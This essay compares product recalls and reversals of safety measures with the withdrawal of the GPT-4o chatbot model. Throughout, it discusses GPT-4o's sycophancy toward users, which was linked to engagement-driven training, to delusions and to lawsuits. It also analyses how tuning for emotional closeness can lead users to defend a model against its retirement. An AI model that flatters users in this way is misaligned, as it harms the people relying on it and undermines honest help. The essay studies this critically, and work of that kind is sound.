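Suppose that 100,000 subscribers mainly use a company's flattering model and that the company makes $200 a year from each. If it withdrew the model, 30 per cent of them would cancel, and it would lose $6 million a year. Suppose also that the model causes 20 deaths or serious injuries a year that its replacement would not. If one in twenty of these leads to a payment, and the average payment is $5 million, the expected liability is 20 × 0.05 × $5 million, or $5 million a year. That is less than the company would lose by withdrawing the model, so it keeps the model.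 Each row below changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Profit lost by withdrawing | Cost avoided by withdrawing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $6m | $5m | Keep |
| One injury in ten leads to a payment | $6m | $10m | Withdraw |
| A better successor cuts cancellations to 20 per cent | $4m | $5m | Withdraw |
| The old model also costs $2m a year to maintain | $6m | $7m | Withdraw |
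| The company has an even chance of failing before it must pay | $6m | $2.5m | Keep |

The decision reverses if cancellations fall below 25 per cent, if more than 6 per cent of injuries lead to payment, or if the number of injuries passes 24. None of these changes is large, and a company could easily get any of the three numbers wrong.

In the starting case, the company's accounts also leave out most of the harm. At $5 million each, the 20 injuries cost $100 million, of which the company expects to pay a twentieth. If investigators could trace 16 of the injuries to the model, as they might with failed brakes, the company would expect to pay $80 million and would hardly need a regulator to make it recall the model. The accounts also omit some of the users' loss, because a subscriber who is heartbroken but doesn't cancel costs the company nothing.

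Rupp and Taylor argue that because manufacturers have their own reasons to investigate the cars with the worst records, an agency with a limited budget should look where complaints are fewer, repairs are expensive or the company is weak. Their data broadly fit this. The government tended to start the larger and less hazardous recalls, and those of older models and financially weak firms, while manufacturers tended to start the cheap ones. The argument applies well to flattering AI models, which attract few complaints from users and are expensive to correct, so their makers are least likely to recall them unprompted.

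Legal pressure on managers also seems to make recalls more likely. Between 1989 and 2015, some American states passed laws that made it harder for shareholders to sue managers on the company's behalf. Hoffmann, Cheong and colleagues (2024) found in *The Boeing Lesson* that firms incorporated in those states became almost 30 per cent less likely to announce a recall, even after accounting for possible improvements in quality. The effect was weaker in firms that paid more attention to their customers. That safeguard could fail when customers value the defect, because they would want the company to keep it.

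### What recalls have cost carmakers

If investors punished recalls severely, companies would take more care to avoid defects. Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, found that shareholders lost much more than the direct cost of the recalls. Marcus and Bromiley (1988), in *The Rationale for Regulation*, report that finding as nearly seven times the direct cost in major recalls, but Jovanovic (2020), in *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation*, reports it as twelve times.

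The finding that recalls lower carmakers' share prices is doubtful. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) re-examined the same recalls and dropped those that overlapped with others, which left 29. Stephan (2018) reports in *The Impact of Automobile Recalls on Stock Prices* that this reduced the average loss from 2.48 per cent to a statistically insignificant 0.31 per cent. That paper, an undergraduate thesis on 201 large recalls between 1980 and 2016, found no average effect either. Marcus and Bromiley found a loss in the two days around a recall, but it had almost vanished within ten days, and most of it came from Chrysler, which was close to bankruptcy in the 1970s. They doubt that such a brief loss would deter anyone. Managers may also misinterpret share price movements. Ford's finance chief noticed that its shares fell on the day a court acquitted the company over the Pinto's fuel tank.

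The evidence that shareholders lose money from a recall is stronger outside the car industry. In *The effect of product recall announcements on shareholder wealth*, Davidson and Worrell (1992) found that share prices fell, and fell further when companies replaced products or refunded the price than when they checked and repaired them. Withdrawing a chatbot model is more like replacing a product than repairing it. But none of this research separates out recalls that owners objected to, where the fall in share price might reflect lost customers more than lost trust.

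Wansley (2015) argues that regulation in the public interest sometimes needs support from one private interest when others oppose it. Rivals of the recalled company could provide that support, but the evidence on whether they gain from recalls is mixed. *Product Recalls and Security Prices*, which covers 1,460 American recalls between 1990 and 2014, found that competitors' shares rose briefly when a recall was announced. Jarrell and Peltzman had found that competitors lost too, and Hoffer and colleagues found no effect on them. Sycophancy affects all chatbots to some extent, so an AI company that campaigned for the recall of GPT-4o would risk having a regulator test its own model next.

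### What GPT-4o was worth to OpenAI

GPT-4o was a commercial success at first. Wu reports estimates by the data firm Appfigures that ChatGPT's net revenue from phone apps rose by 22 per cent on the day OpenAI announced the model and reached a record $20.3 million that month. People involved told the Journal that OpenAI credited GPT-4o with big jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025. Researchers had trained updates to the model on millions of users' choices between two answers.

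The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* adds New York Times reporting that the share of users returning each day or week had become OpenAI's decisive measure of success. The Times also reported that a team inside OpenAI warned that a planned update was sycophantic, but managers overrode the warning because they gave priority to engagement figures. In OpenAI's own, milder account, a few testers had a vague sense that something was off. None of these figures isolates the effect of sycophancy, since people may have returned because GPT-4o was new and capable when it launched.

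By early 2026 the model was worth much less to OpenAI. At the minimum price of $20 a month, 100,000 daily users would pay $24 million a year, not much more than ChatGPT's phone apps had brought in during that one month of 2024. If there were actually 300,000 users, they would pay $72 million a year. OpenAI would lose only the revenue from users who cancelled.

According to the Journal's sources, the OpenAI officials who raised GPT-4o's potential for harm in internal meetings also said they would rather move users to safer alternatives. Staff worked on how to announce the retirement respectfully, because they expected some users to be upset. An employee known as Roon had been less tactful in November 2025, when he called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and said he hoped it would die soon, in a public post he later deleted. The Journal did not name its sources, and OpenAI had an interest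 in appearing concerned about safety while it was being sued. But the company's public announcement did not mention harm, which would be odd if the account given to the Journal were only for show.

### Attachment and acceptance of regulation

Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, asked whether attachment makes people less willing to accept changes to a model. Naito collected 150 public posts (74 in Japanese and 76 in English) about the removal of GPT-4o, all from August 8 and 9, 2025. Naito and a version of GPT-5 each sorted the posts into six categories, and Naito settled the disagreements. Emotional attachment or dependency appeared in 58 of the Japanese posts (78 per cent) and 29 of the English ones (38 per cent). The odds that a post expressed it were almost six times as high in Japanese as in English (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 12.1).

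Naito concludes that users' attachment narrows a "governance window", the period in which a company or regulator can still change a model's behaviour without a fierce reaction. If this is right, regulators should act early, and companies should measure attachment before it spreads. Naito also recommends a short overlap between old and new models.

The study doesn't test that conclusion. It counted expressions of attachment but didn't measure whether people would accept a regulation, and the people posting were reacting to a company's decision. More than 90 per cent of the posts came from X, and the search terms would have picked up people who were already upset. Naito explains the difference between languages by a Japanese tendency to define oneself through relationships, but different habits of posting on X would produce the same numbers. The idea of a window is plausible on other grounds,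 since users can't grieve for a model they never had, but nobody has yet measured how quickly the window closes.

### Whether closeness creates defenders

A stronger claim is that tuning a model for emotional closeness leads users to oppose its withdrawal. This can happen even if no one at the company intends it and the model has no wish to survive. Training on users' choices favours answers that make people feel close to the model, and some of those people become attached and protest when the company tries to remove it. If the protests work, the models that people are most attached to stay in service longest.

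There is some evidence for each step. OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' choices, and many of the protesters were attached to the model. Replika's users reacted similarly when their companions changed. The August 2025 protest also succeeded, which is the step that would make the process repeat.

But attachment can arise without GPT-4o's kind of tuning. Platformer reports that a mourner at the mock funeral for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet said "maybe everything I am" came from listening to it. That model had no comparable reputation for flattery. OpenAI's reversal also restored its reasoning model o3, so affection can't be the only reason a company brings a model back. By 2026 most people who had used GPT-4o while it was the default had moved on, many presumably without regret. The paying users who remained were largely people who already loved the model.

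Researchers could test the claim directly and fairly easily by randomly giving people a warm or a neutral version of the same model for several weeks, announcing its withdrawal, and comparing how many in each group object. Until someone does this, the claim is reasonable for a devoted minority and unproven for everyone else. The outcome for GPT-4o suggests that devoted users can delay a withdrawal for months but may not be able to prevent it.

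### Why the 2026 retirement held

OpenAI reversed its retirement of GPT-4o within a day in August 2025 but went through with it in February 2026. The plaintiffs' lawyers credit their lawsuits, and the timing is consistent with that. The first wrongful-death suit came after the August reversal, and a judge combined about a dozen cases shortly before the February retirement. Once the suits had been filed, each new injury would also have made keeping the model look worse to a jury. But the lawyers have an interest in claiming credit, and lawsuits over GPT-4o can't explain why OpenAI retired GPT-4.1 and two smaller models on the same day.

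Concern for its reputation gave OpenAI reasons both to withdraw GPT-4o and to bring it back. Astvansh, Wang and Wei (2022), in *The Effects of the News Media on a Firm's Voluntary Product Recalls*, reason that negative news about product safety makes managers expect more damage to their reputation, which strengthens the effect of coverage on voluntary recalls. But although news reports of delusions had appeared before August 2025, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back when its users' anger was the more prominent story.

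Running costs better explain the other retirements. OpenAI said that removing old models let it concentrate on the ones most people use, and it later closed its video app Sora to free resources for more profitable work, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. But OpenAI had also wanted a simpler menu in August 2025, so cost can explain why it tried again but not why the second attempt succeeded.

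The biggest change was in the number of users OpenAI stood to lose. In August it replaced everyone's default model at once with one that was malfunctioning, and it couldn't know how many people would leave. It then kept GPT-4o for paying users only and spent six months making the newer models warmer. Those months also gave users time to move their work to the newer models, and some had told OpenAI they needed that time. By January the company could count the people who still chose GPT-4o each day and estimate what their cancellations would cost.

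The better successor, helped by the paywall, therefore best explains why the model stayed retired. The lawsuits and the harm behind them probably explain why OpenAI didn't keep it running for a small group willing to pay for it. This judgement rests on a single case in which everything changed within six months, and OpenAI has not published the cancellation figures that could confirm it.

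## When public demand undid a safety measure

GPT-4o's users won their model back for six months. In older disputes over cars, medicines and food, the public won changes that lasted much longer, and enough time has passed to judge whether the reversals were wise. None of the measures was an ordinary recall, though the withdrawal of Lotronex, a bowel medicine, came closest. The seat-belt interlock was a requirement for new cars, and the ban on saccharin never took effect. The table also includes a rule on magnet sets, which a court struck down.

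| Product | Safety measure | Who reversed it | Time until reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat-belt interlock | Requirement for 1974-model cars | Congress | 14 months |
| Lotronex | Withdrawal by the maker | The drug regulator and the maker | 18 months |
| Saccharin | Proposed ban | Congress | 8 months |
| Small magnet sets | Standard that kept most sets off the market | A federal appeals court | 2 years |

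### The seat-belt interlock

In the early 1970s, at most about a quarter of American drivers wore a seat belt. NHTSA wanted protection that worked without the driver's help, mainly air bags, but carmakers said they needed more time. From August 1973, the agency required an interlock as a stopgap on new cars without automatic protection. The engine would not start until everyone in the front outer seats had buckled up.

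According to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), NHTSA had paid for only one comparison, in rental cars. Drivers wore belts on 23 per cent of trips in cars with no reminder, on about 50 per cent with a buzzer and light, and on 56 per cent with an interlock. A third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system if their own car had it.

Drivers wore seat belts far more often with the interlock than with the buzzer. Observers at 138 sites found 59 per cent of drivers wearing belts in 1974 models, against 28 per cent in 1973 models with buzzers. NHTSA's survey of 19 cities found about 67 and 28 per cent. Belt use then declined as owners disconnected the interlock.

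A belt cuts a front-seat occupant's risk of dying in a crash by about 45 per cent, according to the National Academies, which published the board's report. Raising belt use from 28 to 59 per cent would therefore cut deaths by about 16 per cent, from 0.874 (1 − 0.45 × 0.28) to 0.735 (1 − 0.45 × 0.59) of what they would be without belts. This estimate is rough. It may be too high because people who have serious crashes wear belts less than others do, or too low because most of the belted drivers in 1973 models wore only a lap belt, which protects less well.

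Drivers cared about convenience and about deciding for themselves. By mid-October 1973 NHTSA had received more than 400 letters, over 98 per cent of them hostile, according to *Safety Sells*, a history of air-bag regulation from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Interlocks malfunctioned and stranded people. They were also triggered by objects on the seats, and a firm selling a $4.98 override by post reminded car owners that they had to buckle in a briefcase, a bowling ball or a bag of groceries. After a congressman forwarded the advertisement, Schneider (1974), replying for NHTSA in *FMVSS Interpretation*, called such products "reprehensible" but admitted that the agency's authority ended when a car was sold. The conservative campaigner Phyllis Schlafly complained that the system added $100 to the price of a car, and argued that people who didn't want safety devices "should be free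 to take their chances".

In *When New Seat Belt Laws Drew Fire* (Roos, 2020), the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw says Congress got more letters about the seat-belt interlock than about President Nixon's firing of the Watergate prosecutor. The heads of General Motors and Ford also called for an end to the interlock. On August 12, 1974, the House voted 339 to 49 for an amendment forbidding the requirement. John Moss, the amendment's strongest opponent, hardly defended the interlock and concentrated on saving the plan for air bags, which the amendment also threatened. Few members seem to have noticed that threat, according to Time's *A No to Belts and Bags*. The Senate voted against the interlock by 64 to 21 in September, and on October 28 President Ford signed the law that barred NHTSA from requiring an interlock or a buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds.

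The same act required carmakers to repair safety defects for free. Before it, NHTSA could make a carmaker tell owners about a defect, but the carmaker decided whether to charge for the repair. The new requirement covered cars up to eight years old, according to the Ford presidential library's file on the bill, and the limit has since risen to 15 years. In the White House's *Statement by the President* (1974), Ford praised the free repairs and called the interlock an "unacceptable governmental intrusion into the life of the individual". Congress had strengthened recalls for faults that drivers wanted fixed while abolishing a safety device they didn't want.

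This may have been a poor trade. NHTSA came to rely heavily on recalls, which have had "no demonstrable systemic effect on motor vehicle safety", according to Mashaw and Harfst. The short reminder that replaced the interlock also had no measurable effect. In a 1976 test with rental cars, 13.1 per cent of drivers with the reminder wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8 per cent of those without it. A few years after the ban, overall belt use was about 20 per cent, according to the trade magazine Automotive Fleet. IIHS says the memory of the interlock also hampered air-bag regulation for a decade.

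State belt laws, backed by fines, eventually got most people to wear seat belts, which was the purpose of the interlock. Front-seat belt use reached 91.6 per cent in 2022, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection, Seat Belt Reminder Systems* (2025). That rule requires a warning that keeps sounding while the car is moving and someone in front is unbelted. Most new cars already had reminders that lasted far longer than the old minimum, and buyers had accepted them. NHTSA (2026) has since postponed the rule's deadline to September 2028, nearly 54 years after the ban.

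With hindsight, Congress had a reasonable case against the interlock, which was unreliable and which many owners had already disconnected. Even in 2004, the National Academies saw no compelling need to let NHTSA require interlocks again. But the eight-second limit was a mistake, because the National Academies found no scientific basis for it and it kept the agency from requiring a milder device that drivers would probably have tolerated.

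### Lotronex

Irritable bowel syndrome causes abdominal pain and, in some people, diarrhoea so urgent that they are afraid to leave home. In February 2000 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Lotronex (alosetron), which slows the passage of food through the bowel, for women whose main symptom was diarrhoea. According to the sociologists Abraham and Davis, 40 to 50 per cent of patients improved on a placebo, and Lotronex raised that share by 10 to 20 percentage points.

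After taking the drug, some patients developed ischaemic colitis, in which part of the bowel loses its blood supply, or constipation severe enough to block or rupture the bowel. By the time Glaxo Wellcome withdrew it in November 2000, the FDA knew of at least 49 cases of ischaemic colitis and 21 of serious constipation, according to the FDA's *Lotronex (alosetron hydrochloride) Information*. The FDA had also received five reports of deaths.

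Many patients wrote to the FDA to ask for the drug back, and some formed a pressure group, the Lotronex Action Group. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, told them in *Letter Regarding Lotronex from Dr. Janet Woodcock* (2000) that the agency had offered to keep the drug available to severely affected patients under close monitoring, but Glaxo had chosen to withdraw it instead. She added that the agency was still ready to work with the company on such a plan.

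The consumer group Public Citizen, which had petitioned for alosetron's removal before Glaxo withdrew it, opposed its return. By March 2002 the FDA had reports of 84 cases of ischaemic colitis and 113 of serious constipation. The totals had grown while the drug was off the market, presumably because doctors reported older cases late. Elliott and Chan report in *Alosetron Hydrochloride Tablets (Lotronex — GlaxoSmithKline) Reintroduction* that at least seven people had died. But patients whose lives the drug had improved dominated the testimony at the public hearing that April, and nobody who had nearly died of ischaemic colitis spoke. The FDA's advisers recommended a restricted return, and the agency approved one in June.

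The new rules limited the drug to women with severe, long-lasting illness that other treatments had not helped. Doctors had to enrol with the manufacturer, explain the risks and agree to report serious harm. The doctor and patient also signed an agreement. Later rules, from 2010, allowed pharmacies to fill a prescription only if it carried a sticker from the programme. Public Citizen objected in *Allowing Lotronex Back on the Market Will Endanger Patients* that the scheme would be run by the manufacturer, which had a financial reason to play down problems.

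Abraham and Davis question whether the patients' demand was independent of the industry. They note that the maker claimed the syndrome affected 20 per cent of the population, while others estimated 5 per cent. A company that profits from patients' letters has a strong incentive to encourage them. Even so, some of the patients were plainly very ill and had lost a drug that worked for them.

Later evidence favours a restricted return. According to *Pharmacotherapy for Irritable Bowel Syndrome*, for every 800 patients treated, about 100 get pain relief they wouldn't otherwise have had and about one develops ischaemic colitis, which damages the bowel. FDA epidemiologists, in an estimate reproduced by Public Citizen, put the risk of colitis higher, at 1 in 182 over 24 weeks, or about four in 800. A woman who can barely leave her house might well accept either risk, but someone with occasional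 cramps should not.

The FDA relaxed the rules in 2016 and dropped the special programme in 2023, but kept the warnings. *A Review of Pharmacologic and Non-Pharmacologic Therapies* attributes this to a better safety record than doctors had first expected. The FDA was more cautious, finding that reports of harm had been stable since 2002 and that new users between 2016 and 2020 developed ischaemic colitis at about the rate given on the label. Meanwhile, the number of patients taking the drug had been falling. The restrictions probably helped mainly by keeping the drug away from people who were only mildly ill, since there is little sign that they made it safer for those who took it. The reversal looks right largely because the FDA kept the warnings in place.

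### Saccharin

In 1977 saccharin was the only calorie-free sweetener on the American market, because the FDA had banned cyclamate over a suspected link with cancer. People with diabetes relied on saccharin, and dieters drank it in cola. That March the FDA announced that it would ban saccharin in food, after a Canadian experiment in which male rats developed bladder tumours. Saccharin had made up 5 per cent of the rats' diet, roughly what a person would get from 800 cans of diet drink a day. But the Delaney Clause, a 1958 provision, forbids any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals, whatever the dose. The FDA estimated that ordinary consumption might cause up to 1,200 extra cases of bladder cancer a year.

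The industry's trade association, the Calorie Control Council, took out newspaper advertisements that ridiculed the dose given to the rats and urged readers to write to Congress. Readers wrote in enormous numbers, and the American Diabetes Association also opposed the ban. In November Congress passed the Saccharin Study and Labeling Act, which suspended the ban for 18 months, ordered more research and required a label warning that saccharin had caused cancer in laboratory animals. Congress renewed the suspension repeatedly until the FDA withdrew its proposal in 1991.

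Later research largely cleared saccharin. A National Cancer Institute study published in 1980 compared about 3,000 people who had bladder cancer with nearly twice as many who didn't, and found no overall increase in risk among users of artificial sweeteners. Researchers then worked out that the rats had developed tumours because very high doses of saccharin make crystals form in male rats' urine, and these injure the bladder lining. Human urine has a different composition and doesn't form the crystals. In 2000 the government took saccharin off its list of suspected carcinogens and Congress repealed the warning label.

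The protesters turned out to be right about saccharin, but they couldn't have known it in 1977. In 1978 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences still considered it a potential, if weak, cause of human cancer. If the rat tumours had predicted human ones, their letters would have kept a carcinogen on sale for years. But Congress paid for the research that settled the question, and warned people in the meantime.

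### Magnet sets

Small, very strong magnets that adults bought as desk toys injured children who swallowed them. Two magnets can attract each other through the walls of the bowel and tear holes in it. The Consumer Product Safety Commission began acting against the sellers in 2012, and in 2014 it issued a standard for new sets that, in practice, banned the popular ones. Zen Magnets, a small Colorado company, challenged the standard, and in November 2016 a federal appeals court struck it down because the commission had not properly established how many injuries the sets caused or considered their usefulness in teaching and research.

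Reports to American poison centres of children's accidents with magnets fell by about a third after 2012. In 2018 and 2019, with magnet sets back on sale, they were roughly five times the level of the preceding years. Online selling may account for some of the rise, but the timing strongly suggests that the court's reversal led to injuries to children, even though the court was entitled to require regulators to weigh what users value. The commission adopted a new standard in 2022.

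### What the reversals had in common

Drivers, patients and dieters lost something definite, while the people the measures would have saved were hard to identify. Saccharin had no known victims, and the known victims of Lotronex were absent from the key hearing. Theories of interest groups predict this imbalance, which helps explain why the mail was so one-sided.

The manufacturers also wanted the reversals, or at least went along with them. A public campaign has little chance if no company wants to make the product. Carmakers lobbied against the interlock, and the sweetener industry organised much of the protest over saccharin. Glaxo had chosen to withdraw Lotronex, and the drug could return only because the merged company, GlaxoSmithKline, was willing to sell it again.

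In each dispute, officials could give way without having to say the danger was imaginary, because they could fall back on a milder measure, such as an eight-second buzzer, a restricted prescription or a warning label. How well the reversal turned out depended on that measure. The short buzzer changed nothing, but the restrictions on Lotronex kept it from most of the people for whom it wasn't worth the risk.

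Two other conditions applied in only some of the cases. Saccharin and Lotronex had no good replacement, but the interlock's opponents were happy with an ordinary seat belt that they could ignore. In all three disputes, the risk fell mainly on the person who chose to take it. With the magnets it fell on children, and the public didn't rally to save the magnets. Instead, a company had the magnet standard overturned on legal grounds, and regulators restored a standard within six years.

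### A drug that stayed off the market

Failed campaigns could also have all these features, so the features need testing against a product that didn't come back. Cisapride, sold in the United States as Propulsid, is a close match for Lotronex. It was a popular medicine for severe night-time heartburn, and its maker, Janssen, stopped selling it there in July 2000, four months before the Lotronex withdrawal. The FDA had received 341 reports of disturbed heart rhythm in people taking it, including 80 deaths.

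Patients who took cisapride also lost a definite benefit when it was withdrawn, and they bore most of the risk themselves. But most people with heartburn could take other effective drugs. The FDA had already tried the milder remedy of repeatedly strengthening the warnings, and doctors still prescribed cisapride to patients with known risk factors. Janssen didn't try to bring it back to the general market. Patients with no alternative could still apply for it through a restricted research programme, and about 1,000 got it that way, according to Public Citizen. Some 3,000 had earlier received phenformin, a withdrawn diabetes drug, by the same route.

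This supports the idea that a reversal needs a willing manufacturer and a lack of good substitutes. The research programme may have mattered as much, because it gave cisapride to the patients who would otherwise have had the strongest reason to campaign. Public Citizen's *Letter on Dangers of Alosetron (Lotronex)* proposed giving previous Lotronex users similar access under monitoring, which might have ended that campaign as well. The number of deaths doesn't settle the comparison, because cisapride had been on sale for seven years, to far more people. Because the drugs differed in several ways, one comparison can't show which difference decided the outcome.

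### Where the comparison with AI is weak

GPT-4o fits this pattern fairly well. In August 2025 the replacement was poor and OpenAI was willing to keep selling the old model. By February 2026 neither was true, much as with cisapride. But no regulator had acted against GPT-4o. Congress could overrule NHTSA and the FDA, and patients could write to Woodcock, but GPT-4o's users had only OpenAI to persuade. A company afraid of losing subscribers can reverse a decision overnight, while Congress took months even over the saccharin ban. A regulator that ordered a model's removal would be in a position more like NHTSA's in 1974.

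The seat-belt interlock is the weakest comparison. Drivers disliked the device, but few of them enjoyed the risk of driving unbelted, whereas users of a flattering model value the trait that causes the harm. Lotronex is closer, since the same slowing of the bowel relieves diarrhoea and can cause dangerous constipation. Chemists couldn't simply remove that effect and keep the rest of the drug, but an AI company can try to train a model that is equally warm and less sycophantic. A good substitute should therefore be easier to supply than it was for Lotronex, at least for users who aren't attached to one particular character.

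It is also harder to trace a bad decision or a delusion to a chatbot than to trace ischaemic colitis to alosetron. A surgeon can see the colitis, and the FDA could compare the number of cases in clinical trial patients given the drug with the number in control groups. *Efficacy and safety of 5-hydroxytryptamine 3 receptor antagonists in irritable bowel syndrome* later made that comparison and reported nine cases among patients given alosetron and none in the control groups. Saccharin also stayed the same substance for the 23 years it took to establish that its defenders were right. GPT-4o was in ChatGPT for less than two years, so by the time research can vindicate a model's defenders, the company will probably have replaced the model several times.

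Even the 1974 act that gave car recalls their modern form doesn't account for defects that users value. Under the act, a repair isn't adequate if it substantially impairs the car's operation. Mechanics can usually meet that condition, because fixing a defect such as bad brakes makes the car better. But many of GPT-4o's users would have said that removing its flattery, which they called warmth, substantially impaired the model.

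## How users evade a recall or replace what was withdrawn

A recall that goes ahead despite protests can still protect few people. Some owners ignore it and keep using the product unchanged (non-compliance). Others give the product up but switch to something that carries a similar or greater risk (substitution). Non-compliance is common with cars and household goods but almost nonexistent with hosted AI models. Substitution still happens with hosted models, and it may be a better reason than non-compliance to hesitate before withdrawing a model that people are attached to.

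### How many owners respond

Owners got about 62 per cent of recalled cars and light trucks repaired, according to NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025). The figure covers the major manufacturers' recalls from 2018 to 2022 and counts repairs over roughly the first 15 months. For new cars the rate is usually around 87 per cent, partly because their owners still visit dealers for servicing. Delay also seems to lower the rate. About 80 per cent of vehicles were repaired when a repair was available within 60 days of the manufacturer's report, but only about half were when it took a year to become available.

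The rates for household goods are far lower. *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Transcripts* (2018) reports the Consumer Product Safety Commission's analysis of 865 cases it closed between 2013 and 2016. The overall correction rate was 65 per cent because manufacturers and shops had dealt with most of their unsold stock, but the rate for products already in people's homes was about 6 per cent. This rate rose with price, from 4 per cent for products under $20 to about 32 per cent for those costing $10,000 or more. When a company could contact nearly all its customers directly, the rate was about 50 per cent.

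Most of the missing 94 per cent are probably not defying the recall, because the commission counts people who accept a refund, replacement or repair and misses those who throw the product away. Charles Samuels, a lawyer at the workshop, called this the wrong measure and argued that the commission should look at products still in use. GAO's *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2020) made a similar point about cheap goods. CPSC's *Report to Congress Pursuant Section 104(e) Recall Notification Effectiveness* describes an earlier study of 32 recalls that came closer to what Samuels wanted. On average, about a quarter of the people thought to be using the products contacted the company.

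The data are also incomplete. GAO found that only 61 per cent of companies had submitted more than three quarters of their monthly progress reports. The campaign group Kids In Danger asked for the reports on 96 children's products recalled in 2022 and received only 34 with enough data to use (*Recall Reality Report*, 2024).

Some owners hear the warning and keep the product anyway. CPSC acknowledges that people may continue using a product if they think the risk is low, sometimes with more care. Nobody knows how many owners do this, so the official rates can't show how often people refuse a recall because they like the product. Individual cases are more useful for studying these refusals.

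### Volkswagen and the Rock 'n Play

In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars turned the emissions controls fully on only during official tests. The cars drove well, but their exhaust harmed the people who breathed it. A repair could reduce fuel economy or performance, so an ordinary recall would have meant asking nearly half a million American owners to accept a worse car for other people's benefit.

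The 2016 US settlement over Volkswagen's 2.0-litre diesel cars paid owners to cooperate. They could sell the car back at its value before the scandal, or have it repaired once regulators had approved a modification. Either way they also received cash, typically $5,100 or more. Volkswagen had to buy back or repair 85 per cent of the cars by June 2019. It would owe a national environmental fund $85 million for each percentage point it fell short, with a further penalty for California. The Federal Trade Commission reported in 2020 that more than 86 per cent of the people who completed a claim, including owners of larger diesels under a later settlement, had handed the car back. In Germany, Volkswagen initially offered a free repair without comparable compensation. The repair was compulsory, and in 2018 local authorities began ordering some unrepaired cars off the road.

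Inspections and buybacks are hard to copy for a chatbot. A government could hardly inspect people's laptops for a forbidden model. A refund would cost little, but a subscriber who misses a companion wants that companion back, whereas Volkswagen's owners could use the money to buy another car that suited them just as well.

Many parents valued the Rock 'n Play, an inclined sleeper, because babies who would not settle on a flat mattress slept in it. The incline also made it dangerous, because a baby's head could fall forward and block the airway, or the baby could roll over and suffocate. Fisher-Price recalled 4.7 million of the sleepers in April 2019, after reports of more than 30 deaths. Many owners were entitled only to a voucher. Public Interest Network's *Too Much to Recall* (2024) blames troublesome refund procedures for the poor response to recalls in general.

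In January 2023 the commission and Fisher-Price announced the recall again. By then they had reports of about 100 deaths, at least eight of which occurred after the first announcement. Fisher-Price said it could not confirm the circumstances of some deaths, or that the product was a Rock 'n Play. Some parents whose babies died after the first announcement may never have heard of the recall, especially if they had borrowed the sleeper or bought it second-hand. But parents who had heard of it might have kept using the sleeper because their baby had slept safely in it for weeks. Users of a flattering chatbot can likewise see every day that it works for them, without seeing any sign of danger.

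### Tesla's recall by software update

Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver has to supervise it constantly, and many drivers didn't. For years the system checked mainly for hands on the steering wheel, and some drivers found it easy to fool (AgriNews, 2023). One company sold a weight that clipped to the wheel and imitated a hand, until NHTSA told it to stop in 2018. The agency's investigators found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot apparently played a part (NHTSA, *EA22002 Close Resume*).

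On December 12, 2023, after two months of meetings with NHTSA, Tesla recalled every car with Autopilot, about two million in all. It conceded that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse" and sent out new software with stronger warnings and checks on the driver, so owners did not have to visit a garage. Tesla had updated almost 90 per cent of the cars by the end of March 2024. By the end of 2025, it had updated 2,007,492 of 2,031,220, or 98.8 per cent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

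By the usual measure this was one of the most successful recalls in history, but NHTSA doubted it had worked. In April 2024 it opened an inquiry into the remedy, citing 20 crashes and its own early tests of updated cars. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) notes that part of the remedy applied only if the owner opted in, and that the driver could easily reverse it. Fortune (2024) reported that the investigators wrote in a letter the following month that they could not find a difference between the warnings before and after the update. Philip Koopman, who studies automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, thought Tesla had done as little as it could.

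Twenty crashes among two million cars don't prove that the update failed, because some drivers would have crashed even with a good remedy, and the agency gave no crash rate from before the recall for comparison. The optional setting is more troubling, because a car could have the new software and count as repaired while its owner drove exactly as before. CBT News' *Tesla faces new U.S. safety probe over FSD software* suggests that the inquiry was still open in October 2025, when NHTSA opened a further investigation of Tesla's more advanced Full Self-Driving software.

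A software recall can reach every vehicle and still leave the fault in place. The robotaxi company Waymo finished updating all its affected cars on November 17, 2025, to stop them from passing stopped school buses. Most of the incidents that NHTSA identified occurred after that date, and in 2026 the agency also opened an inquiry into the update. Passengers couldn't switch the update off, so their resistance can't explain the later incidents. If an AI company corrected a sycophantic model, close to 100 per cent of users would have the new version within a day, and a regulator would learn almost nothing from that figure. Someone would have to test whether the model still flattered people, under both its default settings and those that users choose.

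### OxyContin and heroin

The best-studied case of substitution concerns the painkiller OxyContin, whose pills release the opioid oxycodone over about 12 hours. People who misused the drug crushed the pills to get the whole dose at once. In August 2010 its maker, Purdue Pharma, stopped shipping the original pills and replaced them with a version that was hard to crush and turned to gel in water. Patients could still swallow the pills as prescribed, but people who had crushed them lost the property they wanted, and heroin was a cheap alternative.

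Abby Alpert, David Powell and Rosalie Liccardo Pacula studied the effects in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (2018). Every state received the new OxyContin pills at the same time, so the economists had no unaffected state for comparison. They used a national survey to estimate how common OxyContin misuse had been in each state before 2010. Heroin deaths rose most where misuse had been highest, as would be expected if the change drove people to heroin, and the rise began soon after the change. The economists estimated that the change could account for up to 80 per cent of the tripling in heroin deaths after 2010. They found much less evidence that it had reduced overdose deaths overall.

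William Evans, Ethan Lieber and Patrick Power reached a similar conclusion in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (2019), using a different statistical method that searches monthly figures for the point at which their trend changes. Opioid consumption stopped rising in August 2010, and heroin deaths began to climb the next month. Heroin deaths rose more in places where both heroin and prescription opioids had been easier to get. They estimated that each opioid death the reformulated pills prevented was replaced by a heroin death, so combined mortality did not fall.

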